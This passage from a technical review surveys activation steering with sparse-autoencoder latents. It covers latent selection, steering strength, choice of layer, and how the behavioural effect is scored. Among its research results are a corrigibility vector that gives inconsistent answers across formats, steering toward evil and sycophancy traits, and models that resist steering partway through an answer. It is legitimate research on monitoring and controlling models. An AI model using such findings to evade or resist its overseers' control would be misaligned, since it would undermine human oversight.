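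Researchers have drawn different lessons from results like these. Chanin thinks they show that existing benchmarks overstate how useful autoencoders are, and he wants better benchmarks so that small design improvements can accumulate. Korznikov and colleagues also present their random baselines as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict against autoencoders. Google DeepMind itself later released Gemma Scope 2.

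The probing result is only limited evidence about isolation. Logistic regression can use every number in the activation to detect a concept, and it needs labelled examples of that concept. The detector that performs best in this comparison may still be a poor steering vector if, for example, it was trained to detect French but also learned to detect men.

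## Choosing which feature to change

One latent in a Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B activates on the names of months, but adding its decoder vector makes the model write the digits of years. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found that the latent activates only on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it produces years probably because a year often comes next in such dates. A researcher who chose this latent to make the model talk about January would get the digits of years instead.

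The encoder reads the activation, the decoder vector is what steering writes into it, and the later layers determine what that vector does to the output. Suppose F is some output of the model, such as the log-probability of a particular word. For a small push along the decoder vector d_f, the change in F is approximately

α d_f·∇F(h)

where ∇F(h), the gradient, gives the sensitivity of F to each number in the activation. The encoder weights don't appear in this formula. They matter only when they set the size of the push, as they do in clamping.

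In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from Gemma 2 9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 per cent. They ranked latents by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers. Setting the top latent to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 40.3 per cent, although this edit altered the activation only a quarter as much. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

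Guo and colleagues also prove that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts generally aren't enough to determine the effect of an intervention. Such prompts show how the output varies only along the directions in which activations naturally vary. Steering can push activations in other directions, and two models with the same activations and outputs on every ordinary prompt could respond to that push in opposite ways.

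The gradient supplies the missing information and requires one backward pass per prompt. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, it predicted the correct sign for 91 to 97 per cent of the single-latent ablations that had any effect, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe. The probe can score below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there.

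### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure detection and production separately. Both scores start from the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to an earlier vector. Applying it to a latent's decoder vector gives a number for every token in the vocabulary, and they keep the 20 tokens with the highest numbers.

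The input score uses up to 100 texts that strongly activate the latent. Each text contributes the token with the highest activation, and the score is the share of these tokens that are also among the 20.

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the activation of the prompt's most active latent. They then find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, t, in the model's next-token prediction:

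P = (1 − rank(t)/V) × p(t)

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and p(t) is the token's probability. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the rank factor is almost exactly 1 for any token that is at all likely. So an output score of 0.8 means the push made one of the 20 tokens about 80 per cent likely.

A latent can have a high input score and a low output score, or the reverse. One latent at layer 8 activates on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Under strong steering with this latent, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Like the month latent, it produced what usually follows the thing it detects. Another latent, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model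 to write about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a higher strength the model repeated "hair".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. The few latents that scored high on both tended to produce words associated with their main token, such as "lenses" for "contact".

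The researchers tested whether the output score identifies good latents for steering by counting how often any of a latent's 20 tokens appeared in the steered text. On average, these tokens appeared about 0.5 to 0.6 times per text for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 times for latents with output scores above 0.9. Some of this gain is due to depth, since latents in later layers averaged about 0.8 regardless of output score. The test is also partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

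Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AxBench, provides a more independent test. An LLM judge rates each text from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues had found that choosing latents that detected the concept better did not improve steering. On Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 and obtained steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported.

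Much of that improvement did not come from the filter. Arad and colleagues' own run without the filter already scored 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. The filter raised those scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, so they don't help a researcher who needs one of those concepts.

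### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

If latents with clear meanings also steered well, researchers could choose an autoencoder by its interpretability score. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such latents do steer well. The study trained 90 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 latents, covering every combination of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs and six values of L0 from about 50 to 820.

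The interpretability score came from SAEBench. A language model reads a description of a latent and predicts which of 14 text fragments activate it, and the score is the share of fragments it gets right. Ten of the 14 are random, so a model that always answered "none" would score about 71 per cent on a latent that rarely activates. The steering score came from AxBench and was measured on 100 latents per autoencoder, with the steering strength chosen on five instructions and tested on five others.

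Wang and colleagues then compared the autoencoders in pairs. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in which the more interpretable autoencoder also steers better minus the share in which it steers worse, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs.

The association was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders. It was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.35 at 80 and 0.18 at both 160 and 320, then −0.22 at 520 and −0.05 at 820. Each figure comes from just 15 autoencoders, and only the first is clearly different from zero. The study also compares averages for whole autoencoders, so it can't show whether the clearer of two latents in the same autoencoder would steer better.

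They propose selecting latents with a measure called Δ Token Confidence. The version they adopted is the change in −log p for the most probable next token when a latent is amplified. If that token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the change is log 10, or about 2.3. They rank latents by the size of the change in either direction, test subsets of the ranking for steering, and keep the best subset for each autoencoder.

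| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52 per cent improvement over the output score, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Comparing the steering scores in the table directly gives improvements of 41, 37 and 13 per cent. Selecting by output score gave better latents in three of the 15 combinations of model and design. Choosing the best subset by its steering score may also have inflated the results.

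Δ Token Confidence shows that a latent affects the prediction, but it doesn't measure anything about the concept. A latent that only disrupts the model can also score highly, so the subsets still need testing. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### What a label describes

Researchers usually find a latent through its label, a model-written description of the texts that activate it. Steering at a single strength may not be enough to check the label.

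In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that amplifying a latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen3-1.7B removed the behaviour the label describes. Without steering, the model included a disclaimer about being an AI in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. At a strength of 1,000, it never did. At 500, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimer, though only a minority of the samples were fully coherent. They found a cleaner change of voice in Gemma 2 2B, which began to speak as a collective "we" at a strength of −200.

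One remedy is to label latents by their effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two methods. VocabProj uses the tokens that a latent's vector favours, and TokenChange uses the tokens whose probabilities change most when the latent is amplified. Both methods, like output scores, can describe only features that vocabulary tokens can express, which would be a problem for something like sarcasm. Jørgensen and Hansen, who treat an autoencoder as a set of probes without known labels, also relabelled latents before steering with them.

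### Searching for reasoning features

Labels for abstract behaviours are especially risky because texts that show the same behaviour also share a vocabulary. Written reasoning is full of words such as "wait" and "therefore". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents that appear to represent reasoning respond to more than such words.

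The researchers looked for candidate latents by comparing worked solutions with general web text. They scored each latent by Cohen's d, the difference between its average peak activations on the two kinds of text divided by the standard deviation. They kept the 100 highest-scoring latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

Next they inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into the web text. In the main experiments, this significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates with an effect size cutoff of d = 0.2, and 23 to 66 per cent with a cutoff of 0.8. Both ranges use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens.

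Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of what activated each of 248 latents that passed, and tried to write counterexamples. These were non-reasoning texts that raised the latent above half its maximum activation, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept it below 5 per cent of the maximum. It had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to academic phrases such as "We are given".

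This is strong evidence against trusting the labels, but weaker evidence that the latents have nothing to do with reasoning. The standard is so strict that even a good latent with gaps caused by absorption could fail it. Running the same search on latents for simpler concepts would show how many of those meet it. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which a test of single latents would miss.

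They offer a partial explanation for why sparsity favours cues. Suppose a reasoning text contributes 3 along the direction for "wait", and another component of total length 3 is spread over 100 other directions, so that each typically carries about 0.3. An L1 penalty of λ = 1 shrinks every reading by 0.5 and sets those below 0.5 to zero. The cue's reading falls to 2.5, while about nine in ten of the others become zero.

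A small steering test on Gemma 3 12B did not support the labels. Ma and colleagues amplified each of the top three candidate latents separately, at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. They tried only one strength, so accuracy could have fallen because the steering was too strong rather than because the latents were the wrong ones.

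### Predicting side effects before steering

A latent that produces the right concept may also change other things. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict these side effects without intervening on the latent. He sampled 300 latents from each of four models and first measured their effects by adding each decoder vector at a strength of 1 to the last token of many texts.

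Effect stability measures whether a latent does the same thing in different texts. If Δᵢ is the list of changes in the model's token scores on text i, and Δ̄ is the average list, then

stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

A value of 1 means that the changes always point the same way. An absolute version ignores the sign of each cosine. Both versions would give a low score to a latent that reliably has one effect in one kind of text and a different effect in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore proposes to distinguish effects that vary in a structured way from those that are diffuse.

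Collateral spread is the number of latents in a fixed panel at a later layer that change by more than 0.05. Duan's main version divides this count by the size of the change in the token scores, so that a latent doesn't get a low spread just because it has little effect.

His predictors included how crowded the decoder vectors are around the latent, how often it activates, which latents activate with it, and how strongly its vector directly affects the vocabulary. The first two result columns below show the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for latents the predictor had not seen. The last two compare latents he predicted would be "clean" with those he predicted would be "messy", on new texts. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

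| Model | Correlation, stability | Correlation, collateral count | Absolute stability, clean / messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174 / 0.214* | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220 / 0.212* | 0.209 / 0.281 |

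The predictions were moderately accurate in all four models, but using them to select latents improved both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Llama, choosing the "clean" group reduced collateral spread by about a quarter without improving stability. The best single predictor varied between models, so a researcher would have to measure some interventions and fit a new predictor for each one. A strength of 1 is very weak compared with the 200 that changed Gemma's voice in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2 small, the advantage in collateral spread shrank.

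Geometry also gives some indication of how hard a latent is to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) used the similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its neighbours to predict the strength needed for a fixed effect. The strongest rank correlation was −0.546. In Qwen3 8B, these measures predicted whether a latent would respond, but not which responsive latents needed more strength.

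### Building a vector from measured effects

In 2024, Chalnev and colleagues built a new vector to produce the effect they wanted, instead of searching for a latent whose decoder vector already had it. They generated text with and without steering, fed both sets of text back through the model, and recorded the average change in every latent of an autoencoder. They used the autoencoder to measure the output and did not need its decoder vectors for steering.

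They repeated this for 50,000 steering vectors, scaling each so that it raised the model's loss by 0.5. They then fitted a linear function to predict the changes ŷ from the vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

Column M_j of the matrix is the direction that raises the predicted activation of latent j fastest. The constant b contains changes that the function predicts whatever the vector. Generic changes of this kind can be large: steering with the month latent had its biggest effect on a latent with no clear meaning that is active on 45 per cent of tokens. The method, SAE-Targeted Steering, subtracts the direction associated with these common changes:

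s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

They tested it on nine topics in Gemma 2 2B, using the prompt "I think". A language model rated whether the text met the goal and whether it was coherent, and they rescaled the two ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. At each method's best strength, the new vectors averaged 0.360, contrastive activation addition 0.217 and the latents' own decoder vectors 0.129. The largest difference was on London, where the new vector scored 0.538 and the decoder vector 0.006.

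That comparison shows that a latent can identify a usable target even when its decoder vector steers poorly. But the method can target only concepts that have a latent in the autoencoder. The experiments also covered only open-ended writing by two base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

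## How strongly to push, and where

Besides a steering vector, researchers have to choose the layer, the token positions, the strength, and whether to add the vector or clamp a latent. The layer and strength form the operating point, and a vector that works well at one operating point may do nothing at another.

### Relative strength

A steering strength of 10 has no fixed meaning. It multiplies a vector whose length depends on the method, and the residual stream that receives the result also differs in length between layers and between models. Relative strength allows for both:

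r = length of the added vector / typical length of the residual stream at that layer

A vector of length 30 is 30 per cent of a stream of length 100, but only 10 per cent of one of length 300.

The ratio matters because transformers rescale the stream to a roughly standard length before each layer processes it. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, adding it lengthens the stream by a factor of √(1 + r²), and the rescaling then shrinks the original content by the same factor. That content keeps 96 per cent of its size at r = 0.3, 71 per cent at r = 1 and 32 per cent at r = 3.

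*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) defines strength slightly differently, using the length of each token's own activation instead of a typical length, so the size of the push varies from token to token. Clamping needs the same conversion. If two latents have decoder vectors of length one and maximum activations of 2 and 30, clamping each to ten times its maximum can add a vector of length 20 for the first and 300 for the second.

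Raw strengths can produce a misleading trend. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models seemed easier to steer when the raw strength and layer were fixed and the score was the probability of the concept's first token. But the length of the added vector ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the stream's, with no clear relation to model size. The paper then used relative strength, chose the operating point on one set of concepts and tested it on another, and scored how far steering favoured the target over a control, such as Paris over Tokyo. With these changes, the trend was no longer significant.

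The new score removed the significant trend even with raw strengths and a fixed layer, so units can't fully explain the trend. The corrected slope was still positive, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73 per doubling of model size, so larger models may still be somewhat easier to steer.

### The response curve

As strength rises, steering usually has no visible effect at first, then works over some range, and finally makes the text incoherent. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive much of this pattern from a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, a difference-in-means vector changes the probability of the next token z to

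p(z with steering) ∝ p(z) × exp(αM(z))

M(z) measures how closely the token is tied to the concept. It is the token's average log-probability after texts that express the concept, minus its average after texts that don't.

Suppose the target concept is joy and the only possible next tokens are "the" (M = 0), "happy" (M = 2) and "ecstatic" (M = 3). The table gives their probabilities in per cent.

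| Strength α | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joy word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| 2 | 9 | 50 | 41 | 91 |
| 3 | 1 | 31 | 69 | 99 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The probability of a joy word follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. But "happy" peaks and then declines as "ecstatic" overtakes it, and at a strength of 5 the model would write little except "ecstatic". The usable strengths are those below the point where the output collapses into repeating one word.

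The theory assumes that each concept is a separate set of words, which isn't true of language, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested it on eleven real models. As the strength increased, an LLM judge's ratings of whether the concept was present mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where the output became mostly punctuation. At small strengths, the models' loss on ordinary text rose with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadrupled the increase in loss. The loss levelled off at very large strengths, where the added vector makes up nearly all of the rescaled stream and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

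When a measure also penalises damage, it peaks at an intermediate strength. Wu, Zhao and Chen found such a peak when comparing target and control concepts. To choose a strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the point where the output breaks down, then searching lower strengths for the largest effect that keeps quality loss within a limit. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a similar rule. For each latent, it tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 of the typical activation scale and kept the highest one that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

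### The best layer varies

Results differ on which layers to steer. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that in Llama-8B-Instruct, steering at early layers changed little, steering at layer 15 improved performance, and steering at some other layers made it worse than no steering. On *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answers, a difference-in-means vector worked at early layers with a strength of 1, while later layers needed up to 5. Strong steering damaged coherence at early layers but not at late ones. If residual stream vectors are longer at later layers, the same raw strength makes a smaller relative change there, which may explain part of this pattern.

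Later layers can also cancel a push. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering happiness at one layer disappeared within a few layers, but steering a range of layers carried it through to the output. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering five adjacent layers because the causal effect was spread over neighbouring layers.

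How easily a model can be steered also depends on the starting text. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports experiments on Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon* in which steering from a calm passage into a storm was easy, but steering back was harder.

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best layer and strength for each concept separately. Steering worked well over a broad range of settings for some concepts but only a narrow range for others. A test that uses the same layer and strength for every concept can therefore make a good vector look bad because those settings don't suit it.

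They also found a way to shorten the search. For each concept, they computed 500 differences between matched activations and measured how similar the directions of those differences were at each layer. Searching only the 15 layers where the directions were most similar reached 95 per cent of the best score in about 40 per cent fewer trials on average. Even the best score found tended to be lower for concepts whose direction varied more from question to question (a correlation of −0.46).

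Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, steered the queries, the vectors that attention uses to select information from earlier tokens. At a fixed strength setting, this changed later activations 10 to 100 times less than steering the residual stream did. That difference alone doesn't favour queries, because the same setting may push the two sites by different amounts. The stronger evidence is that query steering achieved similar success on a path-planning task while changing the next-token probabilities less.

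### Steered activations and natural ones

A steering vector's length relative to the activations doesn't show whether the push is natural. If activations at a layer have a length of 100 but typically differ by only 5 between two kinds of prompt, a vector of length 30 is 30% of the activations' length but six times the natural difference.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured this for function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation. Correct prompts contained ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. Shuffled prompts paired the same words wrongly. The researchers built the function vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token of 45 correct prompts. They then added it at the last token of shuffled prompts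 to see whether it restored the model's ability to do the task.

As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, both at the chosen layer and at every later layer. They scored each intervention c against this reference:

E(c) = average gain from c / average gain from the reference

The gain is the increase in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. An E of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as the reference. The table gives the results on 64 new prompts per model. The task was changing verbs to the past tense for a Qwen model and translating into Spanish for a Llama model.

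| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, at its effective strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At its effective strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shrinking it to natural size left almost no effect, but a threshold isn't needed to explain this. In Qwen, the effect shrank by about the same factor as the vector. In Llama, the remaining effect was roughly half what proportionality would predict.

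Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model normally performs the task by moving its activation along that vector at that layer. In these two cases, even the model's natural activation there wasn't enough. The model may normally rely on other tokens too, or do more of the computation in later layers. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model where steering worked well, so the result doesn't show how often other steering vectors behave this way.

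Another of their experiments shows what better evidence looks like. They trained a model to track a puzzle's state and write it down after every move, then edited the model's internal record of one part of the state without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits. In the first version, a function vector also produced the target state on 64 per cent of test examples, but no more than about 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the record. Someone who looked only at the outputs could have concluded that both interventions worked the same way.

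The Golden Gate demonstration has the same limitation: it is only indirect evidence about the bridge latent's role at ordinary levels.

### Imitating a prompt

An instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations by different amounts at different tokens, whereas a constant steering vector shifts them equally at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had models write responses under instructions such as "be sycophantic". They then ran each response through the model again without the instruction and measured the difference in activations at each token. The differences were large at the ends of sentences and at points where the response could turn either sycophantic or neutral, but close to zero at many other tokens.

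Their method, prompt steering replacement or PSR, learns how hard to push at each token:

h′ = h + α ReLU(w·h + b)v

The weights w and the offset b form a detector. If its reading is 0 at one token and 4 at the next, the first token gets no push and the second gets a push of 4αv. In the main version, training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations match the prompted ones at the chosen layer and every later layer. The training data include only coherent responses in which the instruction worked.

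The table shows how strongly the models expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted each method's strength so that its responses were as coherent as prompted ones.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
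| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

At a single layer, PSR scored 9 to 25 points higher than a constant vector trained the same way. Its lead over difference-in-means was larger, but much of that came from training the vector. When steering was applied at every layer, PSR's advantage over trained constant vectors nearly disappeared, and the constant vectors did better in the smallest model. The model itself may supply some of the variation between tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte found that after constant steering at one layer, the changes at later layers began to resemble those a prompt produces.

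Variable strength helped most with formatting instructions, which may apply only at certain points in a response. Four models followed 11 to 19 per cent of the instructions when steered with a single-layer constant vector and 55 to 66 per cent with PSR, when both methods were trained to make the desired responses more likely. The researchers fixed α at 1 for both, so a stronger constant vector might have done better. PSR did worse on this test when trained to match activations instead, probably because a single direction can't reproduce the effect of some instructions. On AxBench's 500 concepts for Gemma 2 9B, the single-layer constant and PSR methods trained to match activations scored 0.903 and 0.900 out of 2.

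### Recovery partway through an answer

A model can also return to the original subject while steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while amplifying a latent for body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. An LLM judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

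The researchers tested five models on 38 requests for explanations, steering the models with latents unrelated to the requests. They set the strength for each latent so that first attempts scored 30 on average. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 responses, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Restarting and improving was most common just below the calibrated strength. Weaker steering left less to correct, and stronger steering led to repetitive text.

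A restart doesn't show that the model detected the steering, because off-topic text alone can prompt one. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. About 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

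It is less clear how the model stays on topic afterwards. Under steering, answers with no on-topic text to build on scored 8.7. Continuations of an on-topic passage, matched in length to the model's own correction, scored 30.4, and the model's own corrected text scored 54.5. So on-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. Some of the rest could come from selection, because the researchers used only episodes where the answer improved after the restart.

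Some of the model's latents also seem to contribute to recovery. Setting 26 latents associated with self-correction to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while zeroing random latents with similar activity did not lower it. All these rates count only explicit restarts, so they exclude answers that drifted back to the subject with no mention of a mistake.

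## How the change in behaviour is scored

Researchers can score steering by the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, the answers it picks, or the text it generates. The same vector can look successful on one measure and useless on another.

### Answers fixed in advance

To measure the shift in answer log-probability, researchers need a prompt and two prewritten answers, a⁺, which shows the behaviour, and a⁻, which doesn't. They compute

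log p(a⁺) − log p(a⁻)

with and without steering, and report the change. This needs no judge, but the size of the result is easy to misread. If these are the only two possible answers, a shift of 2 can raise the probability of a⁺ from 50 to 88 per cent, or from 1 to 7 per cent. In the second case, the model still almost always gives the other answer.

The multiple-choice rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the answer that shows the behaviour. It is easier to interpret, but it discards the probabilities. Raising that answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent can change the model's pick, but raising it from 51 to 99 per cent does not.

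Neither measure tests what the model writes when it has no list of answers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, added a contrastive activation addition vector for corrigibility to Llama 2 7B Chat. In a system prompt, they told the model never to let users change it, then asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. Given two options, the steered model chose "Yes". Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This single example shows that the two formats can give different results, but not how often they do.

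In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that trained the GPT-4 autoencoder, made a larger comparison. They reproduced three of Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors and applied them to two Llama 2 chat models. Three LLM judges rated 918 written responses from 0 to 10. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both multiple-choice answers and written responses. The refusal vector greatly increased refusal in multiple-choice answers but did not clearly change it in written responses (−0.13 points, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but raised the written score by 1.11 points. This vector had seemed to fail in Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice test, which may therefore have missed a real effect. However, the two formats used different steering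 strengths, which could explain some of the disagreement.

### When the answer letters change

A vector can also raise a multiple-choice score by pushing the model towards a particular letter. Gao and colleagues measured this by keeping each vector fixed and changing what the letters meant. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours in context as taboo, normal or expected. When they built the vectors, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A vector from taboo to expected could therefore push the model towards either the meaning "expected" or the letter C.

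They then reassigned the letters, for example making A expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector that follows meaning should now raise A relative to B, while one that follows letters should still raise C relative to A. The table shows the average shifts in log-probability difference for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift following the letters | Shift following the meanings |
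|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Over the five new assignments, the shift that followed the letters averaged 3.39, or 73 per cent of the original effect. The shift that followed the meanings averaged 0.29, or 6 per cent. The two percentages are not shares of one total, because a push towards a letter can count for or against the meaning, depending on the assignment.

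The researchers also replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3 and changed the order of the rows. The effect depended more on a symbol's place in its sequence (A, X and 1 are all first) than on its row, although it was weaker with the new symbols. A component with 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length kept 96.3 per cent of the effect, while the remainder kept 1 per cent. Building the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options, nearly eliminated the letter effect, but that vector also hardly moved the model towards the intended meaning.

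Meaning had the larger effect in some tests. In the test with all three sets of symbols, it affected the Qwen model's answers more than the symbols did. The same was true of Qwen on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, although letters had the larger effect on average across the four models. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, meaning had the larger average effect. For three of the four models, however, that test used a layer about halfway up instead of three quarters of the way up. Meaning also had the larger effect on NormBank at the halfway point, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference between datasets.

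### Scoring written text

The simplest way to score free text is to count words. Pres and colleagues describe an earlier test of a wedding vector that counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". This method doesn't suit honesty, which has no such vocabulary, and repetition also raises the score. In one example from *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an online report of a week-long steering project, steering a model to be more creative produced "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas". This would score highly on a count of words related to creativity.

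A classifier estimates the probability that a text shows a behaviour, such as toxicity. It takes little compute to run and scores texts consistently, but it may have learned little more than vocabulary. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone to detect the concepts in AxBench. On average, it ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the best method. So a classifier can do well on an ordinary accuracy test and still give a high score to steered text that only repeats words associated with the behaviour.

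An LLM judge is given a response and instructions for rating it, and returns a number, often with an explanation. It can assess abstract concepts, but its ratings depend on how researchers word the instructions and can vary between runs. Human raters can do the same task. Their ratings are closest to what most researchers want to know, but are slow and expensive to collect. People also disagree about borderline cases, and raters who know which responses came from a steered model may see the effect they expect.

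A score based on one sampled response doesn't account for what else the model might have written. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The prompt ended with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the model continued with "latter option", so steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" together had another 0.16. More than half of samples would therefore have started with a word that suggests the short-term choice. Sampling several responses to each prompt would have revealed this.

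### The AxBench score

AxBench's judge is GPT-4o-mini, a model from July 2024, which gets a separate prompt for each rating. The score is the harmonic mean of its 0-to-2 ratings for the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f):

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of (2, 1, 2) give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A single zero makes the score zero, so (2, 0, 2) gives 0, although the ordinary average is 1.33.

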